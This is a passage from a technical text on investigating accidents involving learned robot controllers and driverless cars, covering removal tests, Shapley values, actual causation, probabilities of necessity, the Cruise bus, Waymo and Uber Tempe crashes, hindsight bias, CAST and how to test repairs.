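Suppose the warehouse accident differed from an uneventful trip in eight ways: a new poster, low sun, a heavier load, a second worker, a full shelf, the foil sheet, a wet floor and a stray box. Neither half of the list makes the robot leave its zone, because that takes both the sun and the foil, which are in different halves. None of the four neighbouring pairs does either. The investigators then leave out one pair at a time. The robot still leaves its zone without the load and the second worker, so they discard both. They discard the wet floor and the box in the same way. They then test the remaining four differences singly, and none is enough alone. Finally, they leave out each of the four in turn, which eliminates the poster and the shelf and leaves the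 sun and the foil.

Low sun and foil remain. After the two tests in step 1, the search takes 16 more to find this pair among 256 possible combinations. If one feature were enough by itself, halving the list would find it in fewer tests.

The result is minimal only in the sense that removing any single item prevents the exit. Another set of differences might also cause the exit, but the search stops at the first set it finds. Because features can offset each other, removing two items together might bring the exit back. Investigators also can't test some combinations, such as removing the worker while keeping the foil in the worker's hands.

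The method runs into more serious trouble when the controller is random. In the example, four of the 16 tests include both the sun and the foil, four include only the foil, four only the sun and four neither. If investigators run each test once, and the other six differences have no effect, the chance that every result is right is

$$0.80^4\times0.85^4\times0.95^4\approx0.17.$$

A false exit does the most damage. The half of the list with the foil but not the sun will cause an exit 15 per cent of the time. If the investigators test that half only once and get an exit, they will discard the other half, which contains the sun.

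Investigators can repeat each test 20 times, which takes 320 runs, and count a combination as harmful if the robot leaves its zone in at least 10 of the 20. The chance of any wrong result in the 16 tests then falls below 1 per cent. However, the answer now depends on the cutoff. If investigators count any combination with an exit rate above 10 per cent as harmful, foil alone qualifies, and they could stop there and miss the sun's role.

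Fixing the random seed may reduce the number of runs needed, since each test in a simulator then gives the same result every time. But the search then finds the features that mattered for that seed, and another seed may give a different list. Investigators also need to define the exit narrowly enough that every test looks for the same event. If removing the load makes the robot reverse out of its zone instead of swinging its arm at a worker, they could end up tracing a different failure.

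### Dividing the effect between features

Investigators may want to give each feature a share of the 80 per cent exit rate. They can calculate these shares as Shapley values, by adding the features in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the rate. The method comes from Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s on dividing the gains of a joint venture.

If the foil comes first, it raises the exit rate from 0 to 0.15. If it comes after the sun, it raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.80. The shares are therefore

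$$\text{foil}=\frac{0.15+0.75}{2}=0.45,\qquad \text{sun}=\frac{0.05+0.65}{2}=0.35.$$

The two features' shares add up to 0.80, which is the main attraction of the method. Each share is the feature's effect alone plus half of the 0.60 due to the combination. The equal split is a rule of the method, and no measurement of the robot supports it.

A share of 0.45 does not mean that the foil caused 45 per cent of the exits, or that there is a 45 per cent chance that it caused the accident. It is also not the effect of banning foil from the warehouse. A ban would lower the exit rate by 75 percentage points in low sun and by 15 percentage points in ordinary light.

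The shares also depend on how investigators describe the scene. Suppose low sun reaches the aisle only when a window blind is open, and investigators list the sun's position and the open blind as separate features. There are now three features and six orders. The foil's share falls to 0.35, and the sun's position and the blind get 0.225 each. The foil now ranks below the sunlight, whose two features total 0.45, though nothing in the warehouse or the controller has changed. The four exit rates in the original table give more information than the shares, so investigators who publish shares should publish those rates too.

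### When either feature would have been enough

The opposite problem arises when two features are present and each could have caused the harm alone. Suppose a different robot leaves its zone whenever it sees foil or a flashing lamp, and both are in view at the time of an accident. If only one is removed, the robot still leaves its zone because it sees the other. Even careful tests that remove one feature at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither triggered the accident.

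Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that covers such cases. In the version that Halpern revised in 2015, a feature or set of features $X$ caused an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $X$ had the value $x$, and $\varphi$ occurred.
2. There is another value $x'$, and some set $W$ of other facts, possibly empty, such that
$$[X\leftarrow x',\;W\leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi .$$
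3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The formula means that if $X$ had been $x'$ while the facts in $W$ stayed at their actual values $w$, the outcome would not have occurred. In the lamp example, the foil by itself fails the second condition, because the lamp was actually flashing and would still have set the robot off. The foil and the lamp together meet the condition, so the pair is the cause and each feature is part of a cause. Under earlier versions of the definition, each feature is a cause by itself, because investigators may test the foil with the lamp switched off even though it was on. Whichever version they use, investigators should remove features in pairs if removing them one at a time changes nothing.

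The definition gives the reverse answer for an accident that needed both features. If removing either the foil or the sun would have prevented the exit, each is a cause by itself, but the pair is not a cause because it fails the third condition. Investigators should still name both in the finding, since a reader told only about the foil would not know that the sun mattered.

Holding facts at their actual values also handles backups that never activated, such as the drive in Ko's toy robot. If $W$ includes the idle drive, the component that blocked the brakes meets the definition.

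The definition assumes that the facts determine the outcome, so investigators have to apply it to a random controller one start and seed at a time. In the warehouse runs, the three exits with foil alone and the one exit with sun alone might have come from four different starts, all among the 16 that ended in an exit with both features. Then 12 of the 16 exits needed both features, 3 needed only the foil and 1 needed only the sun. If the sun's exit came from the same start as one of the foil's, then 13 needed both, 2 needed only the foil, and in 1 either would have been enough. The number of exits in each condition is the same in both cases, so investigators need to keep the result of every start in all four conditions.

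### The articulated bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* attributes the crash to a "unique combination of specific parameters", naming the position of the vehicles, the car's speed and the timing of the bus's braking.

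Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, gives three conditions for the error. The car first detected both sections of the bus. The bus then moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one. Within a few seconds of that, the bus slowed down close to the car. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

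| Factor in Cruise's public account | In the recall filing? |
|---|---|
| Position: both sections visible, then only the rear | Yes |
| Timing: the bus slowed within a few seconds of the front disappearing | Yes |
| The car's speed | No |

Cruise does not explain why the two accounts differ. The most likely explanation that reconciles them is that the filing describes when the software could mispredict a bus's movement, while the public account describes how a collision happened. A car travelling slowly enough could make the same prediction error, brake just as late and still stop short of the bus. Speed would then have helped trigger the collision but not the prediction error.

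Cruise's cars encountered similar buses every day. Seeing the front section as well as the rear may have contributed to the crash, since a car that had never seen the front would have been less likely to predict the rear section's movement from it. An investigator who looked only for unfamiliar objects would have missed this, because each part of the sequence is ordinary on a city street.

Cruise supports its claim of rarity with simulations and its record of more than a million driverless miles without another such collision. However, the filing dates the faulty part of the software to a release on 12 January, only 70 days before the crash, so any miles driven before then do not show how often that software would fail.

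According to Cruise, the simulations found a repeat extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. If so, the three conditions in the filing are not enough to make a collision likely, and exact distances, speeds or times must matter too. Cruise published no table of results with each condition removed, so readers cannot check whether all of them were needed. Four sets of reruns would help:

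- Keep the front section of the bus visible throughout.
- Hide the front section from the start, so that the car never identifies it.
- Let the bus brake in the same place but several seconds later.
- Keep the bus's movements the same and vary only the car's speed.

For the last set, investigators should record both the software's prediction and whether the vehicles touch. If the prediction is wrong at every speed but the vehicles touch only at some speeds, then speed contributed to the collision but not to the prediction error. Neither account specifies how much of the prediction software was learned, and the recall filing lists the cause as not reported.

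### The hidden police officer

Losing sight of a police officer also contributed to a Waymo car's collision on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian news report, summarises the account in Waymo's recall filing. The car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

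Waymo's earlier *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same crash, though the public copy redacts the day and the street names. In May, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at an intersection controlled by police and entered it after cross traffic cleared. An officer had directed a passenger car into the intersection from the side. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the two vehicles touched. The report lists the Waymo car's speed as 8 mph. Both vehicles needed towing, and Waymo reported no injuries.

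If the two reports do describe one event, Waymo left the most important features out of the first: an officer had told its car to stop, traffic had then hidden the officer, and an obstruction had hidden the other vehicle. An investigator with only the crash report might have concluded that the car misjudged a gap. Searching through combinations of features cannot find one that is missing from the list, so investigators should build the list from every record they have before they start removing features.

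Either the officer's signal or the crossing traffic could have been enough to keep the car waiting, so it would probably also have waited in a rerun without the officer. The signal became important only once the road cleared, and by then the traffic had hidden the officer. To test whether the signal affected the car, investigators therefore have to continue the rerun after the last crossing vehicle leaves.

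TecnoAndroid's conclusion that the car did not remember the gesture is plausible, but the sequence of events does not establish it. The software might have stored the signal until it expired, or it might have treated the clear road as permission to go. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms only that the car followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

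In the bus crash, Cruise's software kept relying on a prediction about something it could no longer detect. Waymo's car, in its own incident, apparently stopped acting on a signal once the source was out of view. Giving more weight to everything hidden might have kept the Waymo car at the line, but it could have made the Cruise car brake even later.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November 2026, after finishing a software update on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The public accounts do not describe reruns with the features separated, but two changes would produce a table like the one for the warehouse:

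| | Other vehicle in plain view | Other vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visible throughout | The car should wait | The car should wait |
| Officer hidden after signalling | The car may set off, but could yield in time | The conditions of the crash |

If collisions occur only in the bottom right cell, the crash needed both obstructions. If they also occur when the other vehicle is visible, hiding the officer was enough. Investigators should record departures from the stop line separately from collisions, because a car that sets off against an officer's signal has done something wrong even if the road is empty. They could also vary how long the officer stays hidden. If the car waits after one second but leaves after five, the software probably stored the signal and let it expire.

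## How certain a finding about one past event can be

Reruns measure how often a robot fails under given conditions, but they cannot show for certain what caused a particular accident. In low sun, the warehouse robot left its zone in 80 per cent of runs with the foil sheet and in 5 per cent without it, so the foil clearly raises the exit rate. This does not prove that the foil caused the exit that injured the worker, because the robot sometimes leaves its zone in low sun without the foil and might have done so on that occasion.

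### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out how much such rates reveal about a single case. The quantity they wanted is the probability of necessity: the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the feature, given that both the feature and the outcome did occur. In symbols,

$$PN=P(Y_{x'}=\text{false}\mid X=\text{true},\ Y=\text{true}).$$

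Here $X$ is true if the foil was present, $Y$ is true if the robot left its zone, and $Y_{x'}$ is what would have happened without the foil. Nobody can observe the same moment both with and without foil, but the rates limit the answer:

$$\frac{\max[0,\;p_1-p_0]}{p_1}\;\le\;PN\;\le\;\frac{\min[p_1,\;1-p_0]}{p_1},$$

where $p_1$ is the exit rate with the feature and $p_0$ the rate without it.

Out of every 100 runs with the foil, 80 end in an exit. At most 5 of those would have ended that way without the foil, so at least 75 of the 80 exits would not have happened without it. The foil's probability of necessity is therefore at least $0.75/0.80$, or about 0.94. With the foil present throughout, removing the low sun cuts the exit rate from 80 to 15 per cent, so the sun's probability of necessity is at least $0.65/0.80$, or about 0.81. The upper limit is 1 in both cases.

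More reruns of the same kind would not close the gap between 0.94 and 1. Suppose the controller draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 at the start of each run, and with the foil the robot leaves its zone whenever $u$ is below 0.80. In one version of the software, the robot leaves without the foil when $u$ is below 0.05, so those draws lead to an exit either way, and the probability of necessity is 0.94. In another version, it leaves without the foil when $u$ is above 0.95, so no draw leads to an exit both with and without the foil, and the probability is 1. The two versions have identical exit rates, so only matched runs, which use the same draw with and without the foil, can distinguish them. This is one more reason to publish the outcome of every pair.

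### What the bounds assume

The formula requires exogeneity, which means that whether the foil was present is unrelated to how the robot would have behaved with or without it. This holds in the reruns, because the investigators decided when to add the foil, but it may not hold for the accident. For example, workers may carry foil only when the loading door is open, and the open door also lets in glare. If, with the door open, the robot would leave its zone in 40 per cent of runs without foil and still in 80 per cent with it, the lower limit falls from 0.94 to 0.50. The reruns should therefore reproduce both the foil and the circumstances in which people carry it.

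If the foil can also never prevent an exit (an assumption called monotonicity), the lower limit is the exact value. This assumption can be hard to defend, because a foil sheet might hide a stray box that the robot would otherwise have swerved out of its zone to avoid. Unless investigators can exclude such cases, they should report "at least 0.94".

Records of ordinary operation can sometimes answer a question that an experiment leaves open. Tian and Pearl give the example of an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the lower limit on the probability that the drug caused a given user's death is only 0.125. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Those 28 deaths among 2,000 patients are 14 per 1,000, which is the full death rate expected from the experiment if nobody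 takes the drug. None of the users would therefore have died without it, so the drug caused both deaths among users. The numbers are contrived, and real ones would have sampling error, but records of a robot's uneventful trips could add to the evidence from reruns in the same way.

Courts have often treated a doubling of the rate as the threshold for legal responsibility, because a ratio above 2 puts the probability of necessity above one half. The foil and the sun both exceed this threshold, since the foil multiplies the exit rate by 16 and the sun multiplies it by about 5. But a ratio below 2 does not show that the probability of necessity is below one half. If a feature raises the exit rate from 40 to 50 per cent, its probability of necessity can be anything from 0.2 to 1.

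Better records can narrow such a wide range. Suppose the camera lens was clean in half of those runs, where the feature raised the exit rate from 20 to 80 per cent, and dusty in the other half, where the feature lowered it from 60 to 20 per cent. The overall rates are still 40 and 50 per cent, but if the logs record that the lens was clean at the time of the accident, the lower limit rises from 0.2 to 0.75. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds from such extra measurements, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens them with partial knowledge of what influences what.

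### Why the two figures add up to more than one

The lower limits for the foil and the sun add up to 1.75 because an exit that needed both features counts in full toward each. The excess over 1 is the smallest possible overlap, so the chance that the accident needed both is at least 0.75. The probabilities can also add up to zero, as they do when the robot that reacts to either foil or a flashing lamp has both in view.

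These figures also treat the measured rates as exact, although each comes from 20 runs. The foil's 0.94 depends on a single exit without foil. Three exits would have given 0.81. The usual approximation for a ratio of two rates gives these 95 per cent intervals for the lower limits, assuming that the same rates hold with more runs:

| Feature | Estimated lower limit | Interval, 20 runs per condition | Interval, 200 runs per condition |
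|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | 0.94 | 0.57–0.99 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Low sun | 0.81 | 0.46–0.94 | 0.74–0.87 |

The approximation is crude with so few exits. Still, with 20 runs the interval for the sun extends below one half, so investigators could not yet say with 95 per cent confidence that the accident probably needed the low sun, though they could say this about the foil.

### What prevents an exact repeat

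Tian and Pearl point out that using these bounds to choose an action requires the unknown facts of the case to stay constant. They consider this reasonable in diagnosing physical systems, where the unknowns are fixed characteristics of a device. Unlike a worn wheel, many of the unknowns in a robot accident are not fixed characteristics of the device.

| What investigators cannot repeat | Conclusion that survives | Record that would have helped |
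|---|---|---|
| The controller's random draws | How likely the swing was, given the recorded inputs | The random numbers used at each decision |
| The exact timing | Whether the foil raises the exit rate across the robot's normal range of delays | The times at which the network read each image and sent each command |
| The physical state of the scene | Whether the foil can trigger an exit in some plausible arrangement | A second camera's video, the weight of the load, a photograph of the lens |
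| The network, because the developer has since replaced it | What reached the cameras, and what the training data contained | An archived copy of the weights and the surrounding software |

Even if investigators save the random numbers, a rerun without the foil may not match them to the same decisions. If the controller plans more often when the view is unclear, removing the foil changes how many numbers it draws, so every later decision uses a different number than it did in the original run. In simulation, investigators can avoid this by assigning each number to a moment in time rather than using the numbers in order.

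Small timing differences can grow for the same reason small errors do. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in that time. If a busy computer picks up one picture late, the next movement starts from a slightly different place, and the following pictures differ too. Investigators should measure the delays on the real robot and sample delays from that range in the reruns.

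The angle of the foil is one physical detail that nobody records. Tilting a mirror by 1 degree turns the reflected light by 2, which moves the beam about 10 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres. Suppose the glare reaches the camera at one in five of the plausible angles, and the robot leaves its zone in 80 per cent of runs at those angles and in 5 per cent at the rest, the same as without foil. The exit rate across all the angles is then 20 per cent, and the foil's probability of necessity is at least $(0.20-0.05)/0.20=0.75$. Not knowing the angle weakens the finding but does not overturn it. A second camera that showed the glare striking the lens would raise the lower bound back to 0.94.

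A finding is even less certain if the controller's network has been replaced since the event. Reruns with the new network show only how that network behaves, and retraining on the old data would produce yet another network. Koopman makes a similar point about safety records in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He argues that if Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses only in autumn 2025, their earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new software would behave. Without the old weights, investigators can still establish that the foil was in view and absent from the demonstrations, but not that the controller's output depended on it.

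### Judging an event whose ending is known

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups first read that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group. Over six versions of the experiment, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

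The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who read that the British won thought this was important, while those who read that the Gurkhas won thought it was fairly irrelevant. Similarly, an investigator who already knows that the arm hit the worker may see the foil as an obvious hazard rather than a background detail.

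FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful later attempt to repeat the result, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed attempts. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, though pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure may be the same experiment, since both examined depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words.

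The wider research on hindsight bias suggests that the effect is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and described the effect as small, with a correlation of 0.17. For two groups of equal size, that correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews largely agree.

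Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge a decision by its result even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Over seven such pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

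This finding has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said the outcome should not count showed an effect of 0.64. Outcomes also sway experts. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in versions that differed only in how badly the patient was hurt. The anaesthetists were about 30 per cent more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

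These biases are less likely to distort a count of zone exits, because the robot either crossed the line or did not. They are more likely to distort how investigators choose which features to test, or how they decide whether the engineers should have foreseen the accident. An engineer who approved training data without foil made the same decision whether the arm later hit a worker or a cardboard box. But Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can properly change beliefs about the odds in similar situations, and a serious accident is some reason to think that the robot was more dangerous than its designers believed.

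### Remedies and how well they work

Telling people to ignore the outcome is the simplest remedy, but it is unreliable. When Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who had never learned it. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports one encouraging result, in which people who had already judged an event in hindsight lowered their average estimate from 59 to 49 per cent when asked to judge it as if in foresight.

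Hiding the outcome is safer, because reviewers cannot be swayed by an outcome they don't know. PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, recommends this for reviews of medical errors, along with an independent panel that assesses the process of care. In the warehouse case, reviewers could watch a clip that stops before the arm swings, mixed in with clips from uneventful trips, and mark every point where they would have stopped the robot. If six of ten reviewers stop the robot in the accident clip, and five of ten stop it in a typical uneventful clip, the danger was not obvious beforehand. The people who run the removal tests have to know what happened, so somebody else should do this review.

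Training may also help. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) had professional investigators work through a mock industrial accident after reading about the past safety of the worker or the equipment. This information biased their findings. A short course reduced this bias by teaching them about tunnel vision, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. Investigators she surveyed said they usually know the people and machines involved and consider this mostly an advantage.

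There is a good reason to write down predictions before the reruns, but less direct evidence that it helps, because none of these experiments tested it on accident investigators. Each investigator would record the exit rates they expect with the foil, without it and with a cardboard sheet, and the result that would make them stop suspecting the foil. An investigator who predicted 50 per cent without the foil could not later claim to have known it would be 5. Investigators could also easily copy a further step that Aiyer and colleagues took in their own study, where two team members separately wrote analysis plans and the team followed the most conservative combination of the two.

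### The developer or an outsider

The developer of a controller can start work immediately because it has the weights, the training data, a simulator and people who know how the parts fit together. Waymo, for example, began installing its tow-truck fix nine days after the two collisions. An outside team first has to obtain the materials and learn how the parts fit together. When the NTSB began to investigate Waymo's school bus incidents, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

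A fast repair is worth less if it does not work, and by Koopman's count Waymo had already failed twice to fix the school bus problem. A developer also has a stake in what the investigation finds, because "a rare combination that nobody could have foreseen" is less damaging to it than "a defect we knew about". Cruise's reports left out the dragging, which is a reason not to rely on a company's account alone. Companies also usually keep even honest internal investigations private. Koopman thinks that much of the value of an NTSB investigation lies in recommendations that let other companies learn what Waymo would otherwise keep secret.

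Outsiders can also examine matters that a company would find awkward to investigate itself. The NTSB's inquiry into the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, covered the test car's automation, the supervision of its safety driver, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policy, according to the agency's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026). But such investigations are scarce. In April 2026 the agency listed two completed investigations of developmental automated driving systems and two in progress. Its recommendations are not binding, and Koopman notes that it has rated several responses from NHTSA, another federal agency, as unacceptable. Warehouse robots are outside the NTSB's remit.

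Independent investigators can still be biased by hindsight, because they also know the outcome. Hiring an outside firm does not make an investigation independent if the developer pays for it and controls what the firm can see, as the reports on the Cruise crash illustrate.

In the better arrangements, the developer supplies knowledge but doesn't decide the conclusion. In NTSB investigations, companies can join the fact-finding as parties and contribute technical staff, but only the agency does the analysis. The owner of the warehouse robot could arrange something similar by contract. On the first day, an outside body would take a sealed copy of the weights, software and recordings. It would choose the features to remove, the starting positions and the definition of a harmful run, and the developer would carry out the reruns on its own machines. The final report could give all the exit rates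 without revealing the weights, and include the developer's objections beside the findings.

The outside body would also need to check the developer's results. For example, it could repeat 20 of the 80 warehouse reruns, chosen at random, using the sealed copy and the same seeds. If the developer had misreported 8 of the 80, the outside body would have about a 91 per cent chance of catching at least one. This works only if a rerun with the same seed always gives the same result, so the developer should have to demonstrate that before the tests begin.

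## From the trigger to the root cause and the repair

Banning foil sheets from the warehouse would prevent an exact repeat of the accident, but glare from a mirrored trolley might cause another. To prevent that too, investigators have to find out why glare from a sheet of foil could lead to an injury.

### Why the trigger could do harm

Investigators should ask why the training data lacked the trigger, why testing missed it, why nothing stopped the motion, and who accepted the risk. Suppose they find the following in the warehouse case.

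The developer recorded most of the 12,000 demonstrations around midday, which is why few have low sun. They contain no foil because it arrived later, with a new customer's goods. Leaving it out was not a mistake, but nobody was responsible for telling the developer when the goods changed.

The developer tested each new version on demonstrations held back from training. These came from the same recording sessions as the training data and had the same gaps, so a perfect score on them was no evidence that the controller could handle foil or low sun.

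The zone software did react, but too late. It waits before cutting power, and the update had lengthened that wait from 0.1 seconds to 1 second because workers had complained about false stops. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 15 centimetres in 0.1 seconds and 1.5 metres in 1 second. The earlier reruns of the old version had used the old network with the new zone software, so they could not show the effect of the longer wait.

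An engineer had changed the delay in a settings file without needing approval. The warehouse manager was glad to see fewer stops but did not know the reason. Nobody had accepted the risk, because it had gone unnoticed.

Each answer suggests a different repair. Of these, only restoring the shorter delay could have protected the worker without anyone having thought of foil.

### Limits outside the network

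An outer safety limit stops the robot at a boundary, whatever motion the network requests. It does not need to recognise foil, but it has to act early enough. If a worker and a robot approach each other, the limit must begin to react when they are at least this far apart:

$$S=v_h\left(t_r+\frac{v_r}{b}\right)+v_r t_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2b}.$$

Here $v_h$ is the worker's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the limit's reaction time and $b$ the robot's braking rate. The first term is how far the worker walks before the robot stops. The other two are how far the robot travels before and during braking. If the worker moves at 1.4 metres per second, the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and the braking rate is 2 metres per second squared, the distance is 1.9 metres for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 4.5 metres for 1 second. Engineers must also add the reach of the arm and an allowance for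 measurement error.

The limit should not share the controller's weaknesses. Suppose the limit fails once in 1,000 tests. If its failures are unrelated to glare, it reduces the exit rate with foil and low sun from 80 per cent to 0.08 per cent. But if it detects people through the same camera and glare blinds it in half of those exits, the rate is still 40 per cent. Investigators should test the limit under the lighting conditions of the accident as well as in an ordinary aisle.

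### CAST and the crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier movement. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

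When an investigator arranges such facts in a single chain and asks "why?" about one link after another, the answer depends on where the investigator starts and stops. The chain here could be written as four links: the pedestrian crossed in an unexpected place, the software misjudged her path, the car did not brake, and the driver looked up too late. An investigator who starts with the driver will arrive at the driver's phone, and one who starts with the software will arrive at its classifier.

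CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure of control and examines everyone and everything that should have kept the system safe. It has five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts. Define the hazard and the safety limits that should have prevented it, then describe the events without blaming anybody.
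2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Examine each part of that structure. Establish what it should have done, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, pressure to save money or a gradual loss of caution.
5. Recommend changes, make somebody responsible for each, and plan how to check that they work.

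The NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash illustrate what analysts look for when they use CAST, although the NTSB did not use the method itself. The control structure had at least four levels. The software drove the car, the safety driver supervised the software, Uber's managers supervised the driver, and public authorities supervised Uber. The NTSB lists four groups of issues in much the same order.

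Uber had designed the car to hold back braking for one second after it recognised a danger, because false alarms could make it brake hard unnecessarily. In Tempe that second began 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the car travelled roughly 18 metres during it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, out of concern that the two systems would interfere with each other.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on and 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. This is close to a removal test, since it restored the missing limit and kept the pedestrian in the road. It is good evidence that an independent limit would have helped, although Volvo had an interest in the result.

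The safety driver was supposed to make up for these gaps, but she was watching her phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings of drivers at work. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan. Arizona did little to supervise the tests.

The NTSB put the driver's distraction first in its statement of probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Leveson objects to ranking causes this way because people looking for one root cause tend to stop at the person nearest the accident. A replacement driver would have had the same dull task, weak supervision and car.

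CAST's higher-level findings depend on judgement, because investigators cannot rerun a company with a better safety culture the way engineers can rerun a crash with the brakes switched on. This is a weakness, since hindsight can make any manager look careless. Investigators can reduce the problem by tying each such finding to a dated decision with a clear path to the harm. The decision to remove the second crew member is one example, whereas "poor safety culture" is too vague to check by itself.

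### Testing a repair

Suppose the warehouse developer retrains the controller with foil in the demonstrations and also restores the 0.1-second delay. The developer should test the two repairs separately, because in a combined test the quicker limit may hide that the controller still swings at people.

The first test of a repair is to replay the original event. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran its revised software on the sensor data from that night. It told the NTSB that the new software would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and begun braking about 4 seconds before the time of impact. A repair that fails this test is inadequate, but passing is only weak evidence that the repair works in general, because the engineers knew which event they had to fix.

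Suppose the retrained controller stays in its zone in all 300 reruns with foil and low sun. That does not make the exit rate zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without an exit is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit of a 95 per cent bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

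For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, 300 clean reruns give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the exit rate, and the exact calculation gives 0.99 per cent. A single exit among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the robot meets foil and low sun together. On the earlier figures, that would happen on about 12 of every 100,000 trips if the two were unrelated. If the manufacturer put the repaired controller in 50 similar aisles, each with 100 trips a day, the combination would occur about 220 times a year, and the bound would still allow about two exits a year. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean reruns, which is one reason to keep an outer limit even after a convincing repair.

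The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer runs the same 20 pairs of starting state and seed 15 times each in a deterministic simulator, there are only 20 trials, and the bound is about 14 per cent. However many runs there are, the bound applies only to the conditions tested.

Close variants and unrelated tasks can expose repairs that work only on the original event. Suppose these are the warehouse results:

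| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Foil in low sun | 16 exits in 20 runs | 0 exits in 300 runs |
| Foil in a forklift's headlamps | 12 exits in 20 runs | 0 exits in 50 runs |
| Mirrored trolley in low sun | 14 exits in 20 runs | 9 exits in 50 runs |
| Ordinary picking task | 94% completed | 88% completed |

The controller now handles foil, but it still leaves its zone in 18 per cent of runs with the trolley. It seems to have learned to handle foil but not glare in general. It may also have become worse at its ordinary work, because retraining changes weights it uses for other tasks. Confirming a drop in success rate from 94 to 88 per cent would take about 350 runs of each version, by the formula for comparing two rates.

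The last test takes place in normal operation. The owner should record each time the zone software stops the robot, because such stops are much more common than injuries. The owner also needs to count how often the robot encountered foil in low sun, because a month without an exit doesn't show that the repair worked if nobody carried foil that month.

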